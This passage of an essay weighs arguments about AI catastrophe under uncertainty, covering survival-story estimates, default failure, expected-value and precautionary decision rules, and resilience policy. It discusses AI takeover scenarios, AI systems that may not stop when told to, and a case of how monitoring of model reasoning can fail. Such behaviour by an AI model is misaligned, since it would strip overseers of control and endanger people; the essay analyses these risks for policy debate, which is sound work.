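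The reverse error is to conclude that humanity won't survive because nobody can explain how it will. The paper avoids this by giving reasons to doubt each safeguard. Technical limits look unlikely because progress has been fast, and because AI about as capable as people could help build better AI. A ban would need the whole world's agreement, but every country would gain by cheating. AI may come into conflict with people over resources or over human attempts to control it.

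Oversight has to keep working for thousands of years, and it relies on people and switches that sometimes fail. If the chance of a fatal failure were 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of getting through 1,000 years without one would be 37%, and the chance of getting through 3,000 would be 5%. The paper adds that even if developers make a system safe, that safety may not last, because they would then build a more powerful one.

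Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out a significant risk. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't show this by itself, because someone who gives each of the four safeguards a 70% chance of working gets a 0.8% chance of doom, and 70% doesn't sound unreasonable. But each figure assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. The 70% for oversight has to hold in a world where AI is extremely powerful, nobody has banned it, and it has goals that would lead it to destroy us. Many people who trust oversight in general would trust it less in that world.

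The paper also says that listing ways to survive puts the burden of proof on optimists. That may improve the debate, since optimists often leave their assumptions unstated, but it isn't evidence about the safeguards.

### Ways to survive that nobody has listed

The product gives the chance of doom only if the list is complete. In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that it may be incomplete. Many superhuman AIs might exist at once, some of them with bad goals and beyond anybody's control, but each unable to take over because the others would stop it. Similarly, he says, no human has ever wiped out humanity because no individual has the power and a large group would find it hard to cooperate on such a project. This possibility isn't clearly a case of oversight, which the paper defines as *people* detecting and disabling dangerous systems.

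Dung objects to fixing the list by adding "or something else", arguing that people can't estimate the chance of "something else" without knowing what it might include. Grossi's unknown safeguards, for example, could cut the chance of doom from 6.25% to 0.39%.

The same method can also make doom look likely. If the chance of survival starts at 93.75% and we add four unknown dangers, each with an even chance of killing everyone if the others don't, it falls to about 6%. People who know nothing about what is missing from their list have no more reason to add safeguards than to add dangers.

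Dung's solution is to estimate the probability of doom twice, once from a list of ways to survive and once by adding up the probabilities of ways to be destroyed. Both lists tend to be incomplete, which makes the first estimate too high and the second too low. The true probability should lie between them.

A brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has a simpler example of partial knowledge. You are about to roll a die and have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. If the die is fair, the chance of a star is at least 1 in 6 and at most 4 in 6. You can't give a single figure, but you can rule some out.

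The limits in Dung's method are less secure than those on the die, because they are correct only if people have correctly judged how likely the listed stories are. Someone who greatly overestimates the probability of one takeover story will get a lower limit that is too high. Dung points out one way to catch such mistakes. If the lower limit comes out above the upper one, at least one of them must be wrong.

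In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that their method gives an upper limit. They are willing to add a world of many AIs as a fifth story, but they aren't sure how much it would help. Suppose each superintelligent AI has an even chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has an even chance of surviving. If there are many, about half will be aligned, and if they all bargain peacefully, humanity could survive with about half of the world's resources. But the AIs might fight, the aligned ones might be weaker, or the unaligned ones might find it easy to kill people anyway.

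Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that their list leaves out much. They compare making the list to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons your friend might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. Your friend might have some other reason, but that would be rather strange.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people have held many parties and know from experience why guests miss them. Nobody has seen a civilization face superintelligent AI, so the list of reasons had to be worked out without that experience. The omission Dung pointed out was also fairly large. The reply is right that an incomplete list is still informative, but a host can be more confident that their list is complete.

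Grossi argues that the safeguards may also interfere with one another, because trying one and failing could weaken the rest. After accidents such as Chernobyl, countries cut back nuclear research, and he suggests this may be why they still use older, less safe reactors. A failed attempt to ban AI could likewise leave people with outdated methods for controlling it. It might even make a powerful AI hostile, if the AI learned that people had tried to prevent it from being built.

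### When mistakes usually make things worse

Langosco, whose team ran the coin experiment, defends confident predictions of doom differently. Langosco's *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* distinguishes *default success* from *default failure*. Modern aviation is a case of default success because an accident usually takes several independent failures, such as bad weather, a communication problem and a pilot who skips part of a checklist. A new computer program is a case of default failure because it usually doesn't work the first time, and a single remaining bug is enough to crash it.

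Failure is often the default when people try something for the first time or face a skilled opponent, as in computer security. Langosco thinks AGI would involve both.

Langosco imagines that Alice gives a high chance of doom and Bob calls her overconfident, since people are bad at predicting new technology. In Langosco's view, they may be equally uncertain about the future but disagree about which kind of case AGI is. For example, if a company's head of security thinks its system is almost certainly insecure, the fact that they don't fully understand the system and might be wrong is no comfort, because the things people misunderstand in security are usually further weaknesses.

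Langosco advises being uncertain about particular things. One is what abilities the first AI to surpass human scientists will have. This uncertainty makes Langosco more pessimistic, because a safety plan that depends on guessing those abilities will probably fail. Langosco is also unsure whether governments will agree to limit AI, but is more optimistic as a result, because the alternative was being sure that they wouldn't. Uncertainty can therefore raise or lower the estimate of risk, depending on what would happen if one's guess turned out to be wrong.

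Langosco also accepts that someone whose reasoning leads to a 99% chance of doom should usually lower the figure, because the reasoning could be mistaken. In an example Langosco calls plausible, the 99% falls to 90%. Most technical surprises would be bad, but other surprises could be good, such as strict regulation, better tools for seeing how AI systems work, or more concern among researchers. No single good surprise is likely, but together they might add up to 10%.

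The 90% depends heavily on the claim about defaults. Langosco describes the reasoning behind the 99% as "almost certainly wrong" in some respect. If that reasoning has only a 5% chance of being sound, a person can reach 90% only by also putting the chance of doom at about 90% on the assumption that the reasoning is unsound. This second figure is the fallback from the earlier calculations about flawed arguments, and it accounts for nearly the whole estimate. Someone with a fallback of 20% would end up at about 24%.

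Several readers objected that the fallback was itself in dispute. One said that nobody can conclude that failure is the default without a model of what AGI will be like, and that sceptics reject the model. Another compared the argument to worrying about a huge bomb made from a chemical that nobody has yet produced. Nearly every mistake in handling such a bomb would be bad, but people may be unsure whether anyone can make the chemical or whether it would react at all. Langosco agreed that the essay should not by itself convince a sceptic that doom is likely, and that the case for default failure had to come from elsewhere.

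Failure also doesn't imply catastrophe. Most new programs fail, but they crash in testing and harm nobody. Today's AI systems also fail often, and people correct them. To infer doom from failure by default, Langosco needs the further claim that a failure with superhuman AI would be fatal before anyone could correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for that claim, but it doesn't follow from how often first attempts fail.

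Langosco also gives the example of Covid. In February 2020, some people were about 90% confident that it would be a disaster, and they were right overall, though they got many details wrong. So people can sometimes predict a disaster confidently in a new situation. But they were arguing from evidence rather than ignorance, since they could already see the virus spreading from country to country and knew that it killed some of the people who caught it.

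### Unpredictable systems that mostly work

Langosco says it is a bad sign if all AI researchers are uncertain what will happen, just as it would be if none of a company's security engineers understood its system. On this view, unpredictability is evidence of poor control, and a safe system must be predictable.

Markets show that a system can be unpredictable and still work well. Nobody can predict next month's wheat price, and nobody is in charge of feeding London, but the shops have bread every morning. Prices are unpredictable partly because the market works. If traders could tell that wheat would be more expensive tomorrow, they would buy it today and push the price up immediately. Cowen's appeal to Hayek draws on examples like this one.

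But markets work for reasons that may not apply to AI. Bakers who sell bad bread lose customers, and courts punish bakers who poison people. The people who make up a market also need to eat. Markets still sometimes fail badly, as in the 2008 financial crisis, which most economists did not foresee.

Safety depends on which features of a system are predictable. Engineers can't predict what each neutron in a nuclear reactor will do, but they can predict that inserting the control rods will stop the chain reaction. A passenger on a bus with no brakes at the top of a steep hill is in danger even though the bus's path is easy to predict. If AI systems surprised people only with their solutions to mathematical problems, that would be no more alarming than a chess program's moves. It would be alarming if nobody could predict whether the systems would stop when told to. That would be some evidence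 of danger, because such unpredictability is probably more common among systems that will go badly wrong than among those that won't.

A short essay, *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, uses unpredictability more cautiously. Its premises are that AI is likely to bring more change in a short time than anything since our species began, and that rapid change is hard to steer, especially when it involves new technology and many powerful parties who want different things. It concludes only that the result *could* be extremely bad for people. The argument is sound if its premises are true, and it avoids the reverse error because "it could be extremely bad" is a much weaker claim than "it will be". It doesn't give a probability, so someone who puts the chance of an extremely bad result at 1% could accept it, as could someone who puts it at 50%.

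Sceptics also start from a default assumption. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges describes AI as roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way that physics and biology are, though perhaps more so. Gyges gives two pieces of evidence, and both offer some reassurance. The first is that computers can now understand what people mean and want, which they could not do ten years ago. But an AI may understand what people want without wanting it too, as a con artist does. The second is that training a leading model takes so much computing power that only a handful of companies can do it, although Gyges admits that future systems might need much less.

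So the worriers and the sceptics both need evidence for what they take to be the default. They can't get it from AI's unpredictability or, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, from past cases. Both sides would have to study existing AI systems to find out how often training produces unintended goals, whether this becomes more or less common as the systems improve, and whether developers notice in time to correct it.

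## Choosing what to do when nobody can predict

A doctor who sends a patient with chest pain for heart tests usually expects them to find nothing. Emergency departments test many people who turn out to have indigestion, because an unnecessary test does far less harm than a missed heart attack. Likewise, a patient with a fatal disease may agree to an operation that kills one person in five because they think going without it would be worse.

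A sensible decision depends on the downsides and alternatives as well as the probabilities. People can therefore support precautions against AI, or support building it, without forecasting how it will turn out. Cowen's strongest argument is for building AI, and that argument doesn't depend on AI being safe.

### Whether to board the plane

On Marginal Revolution, Cowen imagined being asked whether he would board a plane that might be unable to land, and replied that there is "no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table". He argued that a country that held back would still go through the upheaval, might gain nothing, and might lose its lead to China. He saw no hope of an agreement to slow down together, when governments couldn't even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. He also wondered whether a civilization too timid to face more intelligence would last long.

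Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that AI was coming and had no hope of preventing even the next version of GPT. But he said he wouldn't board a plane he was only 90% confident would land. If told he would have to fly eventually, he would work on air safety and build a different plane. Even if everyone must fly one day, which plane they should take and when are still open questions.

Aviation did develop in roughly this way. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that getting from everyday reliability to the reliability of aircraft takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence. They looked at how a robotics company might decide whether to let an AI model write its product code. The company would benefit from a documented argument that the model is safe, but AI developers don't currently provide one.

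Cowen's reply is more convincing if there is no time to build a different plane, which depends partly on China. In 2023 Mowshowitz doubted that China could do much more than imitate American AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are critical of the arms-race argument, have since written in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that rivals, especially states, can match the leading models within months. If so, a country that slows down alone gains little time before others catch up. Mowshowitz also warned that treating the race as inevitable would make it faster and less safe, a concern that applies however capable China is.

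Even if the race to build advanced AI is unavoidable, the best available option can still be terrible. Mowshowitz imagined, without endorsing the figures, that humanity has a 50% chance of dying if America builds advanced AI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it first. In that case America should go ahead, but with heavy hearts, and nobody should treat the 50% as undefined and therefore almost zero.

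Coming second may also matter less than Cowen assumed. RAND, an American research organization, argues that early movers may suffer heavily from the disruption AI causes. In some plausible scenarios, a country that loses the race to advanced AI but manages the risks better could pull ahead later.

The end of stasis supports Cowen's case less than the rivalry with China does. If American dominance is going to fade and leave the world more dangerous, that will happen whether or not anyone slows AI, so it isn't a reason to prefer either option. The choice should depend on what slowing AI would change, and by how much.

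### A worked choice

Suppose slowing AI development would lose 1 unit of value, such as a year of the benefits AI would bring. A catastrophe would lose 200 units, and slowing would cut the chance of one by a quarter. If the chance without slowing is *p*, going ahead has an expected loss of 200*p*, and slowing has an expected loss of 1 + 150*p*. Slowing is better when 50*p* is more than 1, that is, when *p* is above 2%.

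| Chance of catastrophe without slowing | Expected loss from going ahead | Expected loss from slowing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| 2% | 4 | 4 |
| 30% | 60 | 46 |

The threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Someone who thinks the loss would be 2,000 units should slow down if the chance of one is above 0.2%.

Suppose a government can't settle on a figure for *p*. Its advisers' estimates range from 0.1% to 30%, and it has no good reason to dismiss any of them. It might use one of several rules to decide what to do.

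Calculating *expected value* requires a single probability, so the government has to decide how much weight to give each figure. Even if it gives the pessimists' 30% only 10% of the weight and the 0.1% figure the other 90%, the average is 3.1%, and it should slow down. Going ahead becomes the better choice only if the pessimists' figure gets less than about 6.4% of the weight.

*Worst-case choice* compares the options at the probability in the range that is worst for each. Here that is 30% for both, and slowing down has the lower expected loss, at 46 units against 60 for going ahead. A drawback is that the choice depends entirely on the most pessimistic adviser's estimate. A cruder version ignores probabilities and compares only the worst outcomes. If a catastrophe happens anyway, the government loses 201 units if it slowed down and 200 if it went ahead. This version therefore favours going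 ahead, although most people would expect preparing for the worst to mean slowing down.

*Least regret* means choosing the option that could fall short of the other by the least. If the government slows down and the true chance is 0.1%, it gives up 0.95 units in expectation. If it goes ahead and the true chance is 30%, it gives up 14. This rule therefore also favors slowing down.

The most permissive rule, which the philosopher Isaac Levi developed for people with imprecise credences, allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the range. Going ahead is best at 0.1% and slowing is best at 30%, so the government may do either. The rule seems to accurately reflect how little the government knows, but the government still needs some other way to decide between the two.

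The rules would agree if the range lay entirely on one side of 2%. With a range of 3% to 30%, expected value, worst-case choice, least regret and Levi's rule would all favour slowing, and with a range of 0.1% to 1% they would all favour going ahead. So a government may be able to make a good decision without knowing *p* precisely. It does have to know something about *p*, because a government that knew nothing would have a range of 0 to 100%, and Levi's rule would allow either choice.

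### If slowing makes things worse

All of this assumed that slowing would help, but suppose it would raise the chance of catastrophe by a quarter, perhaps because a less careful rival would get there first. The expected loss from slowing is then 1 + 250*p*, which is more than 200*p* whatever *p* is, and going ahead is better under all four rules. The case against slowing also gets stronger the more dangerous AI is. At 30%, the expected losses are 76 from slowing and 60 from going ahead. Two people who agree that AI is very dangerous could therefore disagree about whether to slow down, because they disagree about whether slowing would help.

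Some philosophers have argued similarly against safety work in general. If a rock climber is bound to fall at some point, good equipment lets the climber get higher first, which makes the fall worse. In the same way, safety methods that work for a while might encourage people to build and rely on more powerful AI, so the eventual failure would do more damage. The argument fails if the equipment can become good enough to prevent the fall, or if a small early slip would teach the climber to come down.

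A government is unlikely to be certain whether slowing would help or harm. Let *q* be its credence that slowing would cut the chance by a quarter, and suppose that otherwise slowing would raise it by a quarter. Slowing is then worth its cost only if

> 50*p* × (2*q* − 1) > 1

If *p* is 30%, the government needs to be more than about 53% confident that slowing would help. If *p* is 10%, it needs more than 60%, and at 5% it needs more than 70%. At 2% or below, no degree of confidence is enough. The table shows what happens to the other rules when *p* still ranges from 0.1% to 30%.

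| Rule | Slowing cuts the chance by a quarter | Slowing might cut it or raise it by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Slow if the average *p* is above 2% | Depends on *p* and *q* |
| Worst-case choice | Slow (46 against 60) | Go ahead (60 against 76) |
| Least regret | Slow (0.95 against 14) | Go ahead (14 against 16) |
| Best under some probability | Either | Either |

So the cautious-sounding rules favour whichever option has the milder bad case, which isn't always the one that is cautious about AI. For a government that fears both AI and its own interference with AI, it may be leaving AI alone. The result is close (14 against 16), and slightly different numbers would reverse it. For example, least regret would favour slowing again if slowing could raise the chance by only a fifth.

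### Waiting to learn

When the probabilities are too uncertain to settle a choice, it may help to ask which mistakes people could undo. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied development decisions and showed that it can be worth delaying an irreversible step even when the step looks good on average. For example, people who leave a valley wild this year can still dam it next year, but they can't restore it after flooding it. Waiting has some value if they may learn more about what the valley is worth in the meantime.

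The same reasoning can change the worked example. Suppose a government is 95% confident that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, and gives 5% to its being 30%. The average is about 1.6%, so it wouldn't be worth losing 1 unit by slowing down to cut the risk by a quarter. But suppose a pause, which would also lose 1 unit, would improve safety only by revealing which figure is right. If it is 30%, the government can abandon the project, giving up 10 units of benefits.

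Going ahead at once has an expected loss of 3.19 units. After a pause, there is a 95% chance that the government goes ahead with a tiny risk (an expected loss of 0.2) and a 5% chance that it gives up 10 units. These average 0.69, and the pause itself loses 1 unit, for a total of 1.69. The pause is therefore worth it, even though the government thinks it will probably learn that there was little to worry about.

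The pause is worthwhile because the catastrophe is irreversible, the government would learn more during the pause, and it would act on bad news. If the government could go ahead and still stop safely at the first sign of trouble, it wouldn't need to pause. If it would go ahead regardless of what it learned, the pause would be a waste. And if the pause might not reveal the answer, the chance that it will must be above 40% for the pause to be worthwhile.

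Cowen has an argument about the 40%. In his reply to Alexander, he said that nobody can do much more for safety until they have seen more progress. If researchers learn how to control advanced AI mainly by building it, they would learn little during a pause. But they can also learn a good deal from the systems they already have, and they may need time to do it. For example, Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning in a small run that was not part of any product, and that run gave evidence about how monitoring can fail.

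A pause can also do irreversible harm. It can lead to deaths from diseases that AI would have helped to cure, and a country that loses its lead may not regain it. These losses count against a pause, but unlike extinction, they are usually ones a civilization can recover from.

### Harm that grows faster than its cause

Climate researchers have encountered the safe-uncertainty fallacy for decades, because opponents of cutting emissions often cite uncertainty about how much the planet will warm. In *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) showed that greater uncertainty about warming means greater expected damage, provided that damage is a *convex* function of warming, meaning that each extra degree does more harm than the one before.

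Suppose, for example, the damage from warming is the square of the warming in degrees. If everyone is sure of 3 degrees, the damage is 9. If 2 and 4 degrees are equally likely, the damage is either 4 or 16, and the average is 10. If 1 and 5 are equally likely, the average is 13. The average warming is 3 degrees every time, but the expected damage rises as the uncertainty grows because a bad surprise adds more damage than an equally large good surprise prevents.

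The climate estimates are also lopsided, with more room for surprises on the hot side than on the cool side. *The climate change uncertainty monster*, Skeptical Science's explanation of the research for general readers, points out that the result would hold even if high and low warming were equally likely, as in the example. Lewandowsky and colleagues add that the result doesn't depend on people's attitudes to risk, and that discounting future damage is unlikely to cancel it. The University of Western Australia's press release, *Scientists unmask climate uncertainty monster*, concludes that an appeal to uncertainty should make people more concerned about climate change, not less.

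The result only partly carries over to AI. In the worked example, the loss is either 200 units or nothing, so the expected loss is 200 times the average probability. Spreading out the probabilities doesn't change the expected loss if their average stays the same. A government that is sure the chance is 5% expects to lose 10 units, and so does one that thinks 0 and 10% are equally likely.

The climate result is more relevant to things that come in degrees, such as how quickly AI improves. If institutions can cope with slow change, but each increase in speed does more harm than the last, uncertainty about the speed raises the expected harm. But benefits can grow in the same way. An investor who backs a hundred start-ups doesn't mind that nobody can predict which will succeed, because one huge success can pay for ninety-nine failures. If the benefits of AI accelerate with its abilities as fast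 as the harms do, greater uncertainty raises both the expected benefit and the expected harm.

Harm also can't keep accelerating forever, because nobody can lose more than everything. Suppose 3 degrees of warming were enough to destroy everything, so that damage stayed at 9 for any warming beyond that. Equal chances of 1 and 5 degrees would then give an average damage of 5, compared with 9 for a certain 3 degrees, so uncertainty would lower the expected damage. Similarly, someone who already expects AI to kill everyone can only be surprised by a better outcome.

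### A risk too large to ignore

Chappell, a philosopher who co-edits utilitarianism.net, thinks that people who are agnostic about existential risk should still take it seriously. He argued in an earlier essay that there are several reasonable ways to estimate the risk. One could start from humanity's long record of survival, defer to experts on each danger, or judge the arguments directly. One could also consider that we see no alien civilizations, perhaps because they tend to destroy themselves. Some of these methods give low estimates and others disturbingly high ones. Someone who doesn't know which method is best should give some weight to each.

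He thought this made any probability from about 0.1% to 5% reasonable for an existential catastrophe of any kind this century. He leaned towards 1%, but admitted that the numbers were more or less made up. He compared the situation to living near a nuclear power station. He would put the chance of a disaster there during his lifetime at less than one in a thousand, but he would still want the station to employ safety engineers. He thought somebody would need to be confident that the risk of extinction was below perhaps one in a million to justify spending nothing on it. No single objection could give them that confidence, because each would undermine only some of the methods.

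In January 2026, Chappell applied this to AI in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*. He argued that superintelligence is only a matter of time, that reasonable people should give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He concluded that the risk warrants urgent research and precautions, and invited anyone who disagreed to say which premise they rejected.

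Several readers responded to the invitation. One, an AI researcher, rejected the 1% figure, arguing that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so it was very unlikely to arrive in any particular one. The researcher also thought that language models were the wrong technology and so were no evidence that it was close. Chappell replied that a decade of extraordinary progress should not be treated like any other. Another reader put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million and saw no urgency. A third pointed out that over a billion people are Hindus, including many scientists and philosophers, and asked whether one must therefore give Hinduism's account of the universe more than 1%. A defender of Chappell's view answered that near-term AGI would break no known law of physics and that some of the world's richest companies were trying to build it.

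The researcher's objection looks weaker after the results in mathematics that autumn, which came from systems the researcher had written off. A probability of one in ten million also implies remarkable confidence about an event nobody can predict. The researcher's other objection still deserves an answer. It is that extra money would be better spent elsewhere, because AI companies, universities and some governments already work on the risk, and because nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist yet. The first reason is about whether to spend *more*, and by giving it the researcher more or less accepts Chappell's point that society should spend something. The second reason would defeat Chappell's conclusion if true, since a precaution that can't reduce a risk isn't worth paying for, however large the risk.

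Chappell's argument supports weaker measures than some people might want. In the worked example, slowing down isn't worthwhile if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%. But a testing programme with a downside of a tenth of a unit that cut the chance by a tenth would be worthwhile if that chance were above 0.5%. This fits Chappell's call for research and precautions rather than a halt.

Arguments from high stakes can also go too far. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compared them to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it justifies any expense. Chappell rejects that conclusion too, and thinks it would be fanatical to devote 99.9% of the world's resources to such risks. If a stranger promises an astronomical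 reward in return for your wallet, Chappell is inclined to think the Promise is proportionately less likely to be kept the larger it is. He finds the stakes of human extinction much more credible than the stranger's. That seems right, but it is a judgement about the evidence, and people who judge it differently won't find his argument compelling.

### Precaution

The best-known rule for acting under uncertainty comes from environmental law. In the Rio Declaration, adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This version of the *precautionary principle* is quite modest, because it removes one excuse for doing nothing but somebody still has to work out which measures are cost-effective.

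Under stronger versions of the precautionary principle, people should not go ahead with something until they can show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that, taken seriously, a strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A regulator who delays a new drug protects some patients from its side effects but leaves others without treatment. Sunstein thought people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. If slowing might raise the danger, as in one version of the worked choice, the strong principle rules out both slowing and going ahead.

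Sunstein did defend a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes to which nobody can assign probabilities. He thought it could make sense to guard against the worst case, as long as people also considered the downsides of doing so and any catastrophes the precautions might cause. This principle fits AI better than the strong one. It wouldn't settle the dispute with Cowen, who can say that falling behind China is a catastrophe too, but he would have to compare that catastrophe with the one AI might cause.

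### Policies that help either way

Narayanan and Kapoor think precaution suits AI badly because the risks are so hard to identify before people use a system. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they proposed making *resilience* the main defence. A resilient society takes steps in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong, even something it didn't foresee.

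They expected the disagreement about AI to last, and they didn't think a compromise would help. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is an ordinary technology, doing so would concentrate power and create single points of failure. In the 2000s, worms could spread across the world because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Releasing models openly might make society more resilient to ordinary misuse, but it might also make a superintelligence impossible to contain.

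So they looked for "no regret" policies, which are worth having in either case. These include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reports of accidents, more technical expertise in government, and research on how criminals actually use AI. In the worked example, suppose a programme to protect hospitals and power grids costs 1 unit and prevents 1.2 units of damage by ordinary hackers. It pays for itself even if the chance of an AI catastrophe is zero, so the government can justify it without knowing *p* or choosing between the rules. Any reduction in the chance of catastrophe is an added benefit.

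Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay gives examples from cybersecurity and biosecurity. For years, programmers have had free tools that find software flaws far faster than any person can. Attackers could use them too, but defenders gained more, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Governments could guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. But restricting who may have powerful models would help for only a few months, until openly available models caught up. Narayanan and Kapoor still accepted that testing models before release could be useful if it gave defenders time to prepare.

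They also want governments to promote competition and open models, which doesn't pass their own test. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so waiting to learn more may be especially valuable here.

Resilience also depends on people surviving to recover. It works well against hackers, terrorists and accidents, because the damage is limited and people can learn from each incident how to prevent the next. It offers less against an AI that could outwit all the defenders at once. Narayanan and Kapoor don't see this as a gap, because they reject that picture of superintelligence as incoherent. Anyone who thinks such an AI is even a few per cent likely will want other defences as well.

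Their position has since moved a little. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organization, STABL, in November. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, although expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in their first tests. They want a broad range of defences, including alignment, and call resilience the most neglected. They also grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they were writing about limits on the *use* of AI. They object to treating preservation of the status quo as a goal in itself, as they think opponents of self-driving cars do.

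Resilience may still be "most neglected" despite the money and attention it now attracts. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", and that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year. But a commitment doesn't protect a power station until somebody spends the money there. In December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warned that America's critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

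Narayanan and Kapoor have a plausible explanation for why governments neglect resilience even though hardly anybody opposes it. A president can restrict a handful of AI companies with a single order, and voters may enjoy seeing the companies bear the cost. But a government that wants to protect thousands of hospitals, schools and water plants has to pass laws, find money and get many organizations to cooperate, which the United States has not done well lately.
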